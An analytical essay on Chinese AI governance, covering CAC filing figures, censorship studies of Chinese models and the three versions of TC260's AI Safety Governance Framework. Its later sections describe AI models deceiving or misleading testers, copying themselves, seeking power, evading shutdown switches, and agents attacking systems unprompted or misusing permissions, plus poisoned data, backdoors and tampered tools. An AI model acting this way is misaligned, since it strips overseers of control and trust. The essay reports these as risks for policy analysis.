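Singer and Sheehan fit the dispute into their cycle of control and growth. The strict rules of 2022 came when Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition and the economy had just grown by 8.4%. The CAC softened its draft after ChatGPT showed that China was behind, when growth had fallen to 3.1% and youth unemployment was above 21%. In early 2025, technological confidence and economic strength diverged for the first time, because DeepSeek's R1 model restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan expected this confidence to bring more control, but were unsure how much the weak economy would limit it.

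Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file. The labelling standard is mandatory, unlike the one on content testing, according to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions. In October 2026, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified, driven by the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Regulators sanctioned apps in April 2026, and rules on human-like AI companions followed in July.

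The filing figures are harder to reconcile with a security-first approach. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total had reached 611 by November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS, and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In that last year, the CAC thus accepted about as many services as in all the time before, and registered apps rose from 306 to 955. The accepted services include Apple's, which completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried by Yicai in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

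Singer and Sheehan treat faster approval as another sign that the CAC is now confident it can control what models say. That may be true, but if strict enforcement and quick approval both support the theory, it is hard to see what evidence would contradict it. The totals also don't include how many companies applied, how many failed or how long they waited.

A simpler explanation is that regulators respond to scale. Zheng Ning, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), says that policy first focused on breakthroughs, then turned to governance as wider use made misuse a bigger problem. According to an official report cited in the same article, generative AI had over 700 million users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months and well above Chen's figure. Scale would also explain the 2022 rules, since hundreds of millions of people were using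 recommendation feeds by then. It explains less well why the CAC drafted its harshest text in spring 2023, for chatbots that few Chinese people could yet use.

### What the controls do to answers

Several studies have measured how Chinese models handle politics. For their 2026 paper *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, but the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. That difference is the strongest evidence of censorship, because weaker technology or a different market should affect harmless questions about as much as sensitive ones.

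The study is a limited test of the CAC's rules. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures were final, so the questions omit later controversies. A comparison between countries also cannot separate the effect of the rules from a company's own caution or from the slant of Chinese text on the internet.

Counting refusals can also miss evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models asked about politics in Chinese often send the user to official channels or hedge until the answer is useless. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The national standard may encourage this. It caps refusals at 5% on the questions a model should answer, but does not define a refusal, and an evasive reply contains none of the 31 risks. A company could therefore improve its score by training its model to evade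 questions.

The difference in refusal rates between DeepSeek and OpenAI's models nearly disappears on everyday material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on Wikipedia content between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. The topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China, the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Most users will seldom encounter the controls, but the controls may still be working as the CAC intends.

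Comparisons between Chinese and American models may understate how far official phrasing has spread, because American models can reproduce it too. A *Nature* study described by Fortune (2026) found more than three million Chinese-language documents from state-coordinated media in an open training dataset. American models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

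The effects of these controls also reach other countries, although the Interim Measures do not apply there. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some models Japanese companies had built by retraining Chinese ones still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards.

### Costs and the regulator's defence

There is much less evidence on the cost of compliance. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five registry filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. The standard also requires companies to update their question banks monthly, have people check data and answers, and employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. Large firms can spread these costs over many users, so small firms are probably hit hardest, though nobody seems to have published figures. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell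 by almost half in the year to early 2025, but Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth and geopolitics as well as regulatory scrutiny.

The rules did not stop the industry. DeepSeek reached the global frontier about a year and a half after the Interim Measures took effect, and according to the official report, 10,740 Chinese companies work in large models, agents, robotics and related fields. The rules may still have slowed the industry, but this is hard to measure because there is no comparable case without them. The research exemption probably helped, since a laboratory can train and study a model without filing anything until it wants to offer it to the public. American chip controls were arguably a greater obstacle than the rules.

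Officials and their supporters argue that regulation makes wide use of AI possible. Zheng calls application and governance "two sides of the same coin". In the same article, Shen Juncheng of the AI company MiniMax praised the policy environment, though a drafter of that name is also listed in the national standard. The standard itself offers a better defence, because it sets out in advance what companies will be tested on, protects privacy and children, and penalises models that refuse too often. If companies had only the Measures' vague ban on harming the nation's image to go by, they would have good reason to censor more.

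CSET, the American think tank that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so fiercely and replace models so quickly. Each company also writes its own bank of test questions and, under the 2024 document, could run the assessment itself, so a score of 92% at one firm may mean less than 90% at another. But CAC teams also carry out their own audits, which focus strongly on politically sensitive questions.

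Even a perfect score would leave much about a model unknown. An answer that repeats an official falsehood passes as long as it contains none of the listed risks. For general accuracy, the standard calls only for technical measures and sets no pass mark. The content tests score replies to questions, so they reveal little about how an agent would behave when sending emails or running code. The 2025 text also no longer includes the warning about deception and self-copying, so a model could do both and still meet every threshold for release.

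## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its three versions

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Framework is much broader than the 2025 content standard and includes the warnings about deception and self-copying that the standard left out. The dangers it covers range from leaked trade secrets to machines that seize control from humans. It is neither a law nor a mandatory standard, so its practical force is debatable.

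### Who writes it, and for whom

The CAC guides the drafting, so the agency that regulates chatbots also oversees this wider list of risks. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, and research institutes and companies for version 3.0. The national computer emergency response team organised the work on version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

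Geopolitechs' commentary on the second version, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, argues that the yearly updates let the CAC stay influential without rushing out more binding rules. This is plausible, since seven agencies had to agree on the Interim Measures and a technical document from one committee is probably much easier to publish.

TC260 presents the Framework as a way of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which Xi called for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the Framework's main audience is domestic rather than foreign, although the Initiative is a diplomatic statement and TC260 also publishes the Framework in English. TC260 released version 2.0 during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first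 version had already led to Chinese standards. The first version also includes advice to choose strong passwords and back up data, which would be odd in a diplomatic text.

### What version 1.0 contains

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has four principles: be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety, identify risks with "agile governance", combine technology with management, and cooperate internationally. It also lists 26 risks. Half are inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and half are application risks, which come from its use and misuse.

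| Source of risk | Examples | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherent:** models and algorithms | Opaque reasoning, bias, false output | Make systems easier to explain; develop them to secure standards |
| **Inherent:** data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks | Filter training data; follow privacy rules |
| **Inherent:** systems | Backdoors, attacks on computing centres, cut-off supplies | Disclose risks; repair flaws in chips and software |
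| **Application:** cyberspace | Harmful content, leaked secrets, cyberattack | Protect models from tampering; guard sensitive data |
| **Application:** real world | Accidents, crime, weapons | Limit functions; trace end use |
| **Application:** cognitive | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare | Detect false output; prevent abusive profiling |
| **Application:** ethical | Discrimination, upset social order, loss of control | Check data and output; emergency controls in key sectors |

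A chart at the end of the document matches each risk with technical measures and with governance measures, such as labelling rules, incident reporting and staff training. For example, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The chart's two technical measures for this risk are that developers and providers should remove functions that people might abuse and get better at tracing who ends up using a system and for what. The governance measures include grading AI systems by risk and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold". TC260 also wants weapons data kept out of training sets, but it lists that measure under data risks, and the chart does not link it to the misuse of weapons knowledge.

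The chart's measures fit the risk of losing control of AI much less closely. TC260 warns that AI may one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The only measure in the chart that could apply is emergency management for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. An emergency control in a power station, for example, would do little to stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

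### National security and catastrophic risk in one list

Several of the 26 risks come directly from national security doctrine. TC260 warns that generated content can threaten "ideological security", and that AI can aid cognitive warfare, which uses fake news and automated accounts to shape a society's values and interfere in its affairs. Under social order, TC260 also lists changing views on employment, fertility and education as a safety risk. Western governments would be unlikely to do this, though they also worry about foreign disinformation.

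The entry on supply chains is the plainest sign that the framework is a security document. TC260 counts export restrictions by "certain countries" as an inherent safety risk of AI, in the same group as hidden backdoors. American chip controls don't make a Chinese model more likely to malfunction, so they belong on the list only if *anquan* includes China's technological strength. The Global AI Governance Initiative contains a similar complaint about disrupted supply chains, and the entry remains in version 3.0 of the framework. In version 1.0, TC260 also tells Chinese developers to obey export controls when they supply models abroad, so it does not oppose such controls in general.

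The entries on weapons and loss of control, by contrast, would fit into a British or American report on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) dates China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control to version 1.0. Version 1.0 came out less than two months after the Third Plenum adopted its AI safety clause, and the Party's study guide to the plenum had not mentioned that danger. The Framework shows that technical experts working under the CAC took loss of control seriously in 2024, but it cannot show that the Central Committee had it in mind when adopting the clause.

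### Compromise or slogan?

The Framework's first principle, "be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", doesn't fit the "security-first" label well, because its name borrows the rival camp's language. Under it, TC260 encourages innovation and promises an inclusive approach to research and use. The Framework's general aims include the instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", but the next line makes preventing safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". Version 3.0 keeps both aims, and TC260 has not explained which takes priority when they conflict.

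There is good evidence that this is a real compromise. In version 1.0, TC260 promises "timely measures" against risks, which is compatible with waiting until a risk is clear. It relies heavily on industry self-regulation and does not propose a general licence for developing AI. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was giving more weight to development than to risk, in what officials said and did. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further in this direction. It has a section on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can test new products with some protection from the usual consequences of mistakes. Under the framework's first principle, sandboxes should leave room to tolerate and correct errors.

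The wording can also support a more sceptical view, that the security side has simply absorbed a popular slogan. The usual phrase is "inclusive and prudent supervision", but TC260 replaced "supervision" with "to ensure safety", which makes patience a means to security. The promise of timely measures covers any risk that threatens national security, a term that the doctrine applies to twenty fields. In version 1.0, almost everything after the principles is about risks and precautions. TC260 includes dozens of clauses on what developers and users should do, but none telling regulators to leave harmless products alone.

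The sceptics have the better case on version 1.0, because "inclusive" had hardly any practical content. Sandboxes and the idea of matching precautions to the level of risk have since given it some. The first principle in 1.0 listed harms to national security first, followed by the public interest and individual rights. In 3.0 the public's rights come first and national security third, before a new item, the survival and development of humanity. The new order may only rank harms by scale, from smallest to largest, so it doesn't necessarily show a change of priorities.

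The CAC can also be patient because its binding rules already cover political content, the most important risk under the doctrine. The Framework can therefore take a lighter approach to other dangers without loosening control over political content.

### Version 2.0: society, open models and loss of control

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. This version added a third category, secondary or "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society. It states that AI reduces the value of labour and sharply lowers demand for traditional workers. It also warns that people who rely on AI tools could lose the ability to learn, research and create independently, and that some could become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems. Version 1.0 had mentioned jobs only in a vague phrase about changing views of employment.

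Version 2.0 was also, in Sheehan and Singer's view, the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. China's government had generally supported such models, and Chinese companies were releasing many of them. TC260 pointed out that a flaw in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain one for malicious purposes. It proposed strengthening the assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. TC260 seems to have had few other options short of restricting releases, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

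Version 2.0 of the framework describes a scenario in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. It adds a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that puts human control first. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These proposals address the danger better than the emergency measures in version 1.0, although a switch works only if the system cannot evade it.

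Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of version 2.0, considered the introduction of existential risk into policy one of its most important changes. However, Concordia AI reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

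### Version 3.0: agents, robots and sandboxes

By the time TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the main concern had shifted from the content AI generates to the actions it takes. Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had spread quickly in China that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent tool, led several government bodies to issue warnings in February and March.

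TC260 now lists the risks from AI agents as a separate group and includes an appendix on managing them. An agent may misuse its permissions, misinterpret what the user wants, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on corrupted memory. Robots also have their own group of risks, since a model's false output can injure someone when the model controls a machine, and a fault in one robot can spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles.

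The framework treats cyberattacks as a new kind of danger because attackers can now give instructions in ordinary language and let AI do the technical work, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind. TC260 adds that an AI agent with a legitimate task might attack a computer system without being told to, because doing so helps it finish the task. This goes beyond Chen Yixin's article of the day before, in which most of the dangers came from people.

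TC260 also now treats loss of control as a more immediate risk. In version 1.0 it was the last of the 26 risks and lay "in the future". In 3.0, TC260 lists models that depart from expected behaviour among the ordinary flaws of present technology, and cites industry reports of models that disregarded instructions or misled their testers. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. Version 3.0 came out two months before *Qiushi* printed its warning about an intelligence explosion. TC260 also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk.

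Xi had called in July for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under control, as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute. The fifth principle in version 3.0 of the framework repeats that list almost exactly. The committee's experts had already written about loss of control two years before the speech, but it gave them political cover to write about the subject with more confidence.

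Version 3.0 treats open models more even-handedly than a pure security document might. TC260 criticises them because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot update every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules in private and outsiders have little way to check them. Even so, a state television interviewer said that 3.0 draws red lines for downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's repost of the interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

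Version 3.0 keeps the risk-grading scheme introduced in version 2.0 and ties precautions to the grade. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. For example, a weak chatbot in a shop would need fewer precautions than a capable agent in a hospital.

### Does anyone have to follow it?

In that television interview, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the main argument for taking the Framework seriously. Wen accepted that it is not mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and said companies should therefore make sure they meet it. The English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), is slightly milder, saying regulators "may follow" it. Wen also expected companies that adopt the advice to win more trust from users.

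Wen did not cite a case of a regulator using the Framework this way, but the idea is reasonable because Chinese AI law contains many vague duties. An official deciding whether a company took "effective measures" needs a standard of comparison, and a document written under the CAC's guidance is an obvious choice. A company that expects this has a reason to follow the Framework even without an order.

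The Framework also leads to more specific standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. In January 2025, four months after 1.0, TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from bodies including a research institute of the police ministry. The group's priorities for the year included risk grading and the safety of agents. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 security threats, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and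 lays out AI agent threats*.

Labelling is the best example of the framework's advice becoming an obligation. In version 1.0, TC260 called for the visible and hidden labels that became compulsory a year later. But earlier rules on synthetic media had already required labels, so TC260 may have been describing what the CAC would have done anyway.

The evidence from benchmarks, which are common sets of tests for comparing models, is weaker still. In July 2026 an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build one. The journalist Richard Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the institute believes current frameworks do not meet the needs of complex safety governance. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in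 five categories. The CAC's content standard also has 31 risks in five categories, and none of the benchmark's six headings mentions weapons or loss of control. The benchmark is therefore probably based more on the content standard than on the Framework.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, has a benchmark closer to the Framework. The benchmark's second version, from February 2026, includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's published results are much narrower. The newsletter ChinAI pointed out that those for the first quarter of 2025 dealt only with hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). The first results for 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices, and CAICT did not name the products.

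The framework may constrain no one, because it lists risks without setting thresholds or penalties. TC260 did not quantify the "certain threshold" for registration in version 1.0, so developers could not tell whether their models were powerful enough to be covered. Nearly all the instructions to companies use the word "should". The content standard, by contrast, specifies how many test questions a company's chatbot may fail. Sheehan and Singer found that the grading scheme in version 2.0 was still rather general and bureaucratic, and that each sector's regulator was left to adapt it.

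This objection is strongest for the dangers that China shares with the rest of the world. If the Framework had much force, its warnings about deception and self-replication should have been included in the tests for public release. Instead, the national standard dropped them in 2025, the same year TC260 expanded them in version 2.0. The objection is weaker for agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and the user makes the final decision.

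Regulators also lack some of the tools they would need to check compliance. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify compliance and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC technical centre that helped draft 3.0, said in the same report that compliance testing was incomplete. China still needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Without these tests, regulators would often have to rely on a company's own claim that it had followed the advice.
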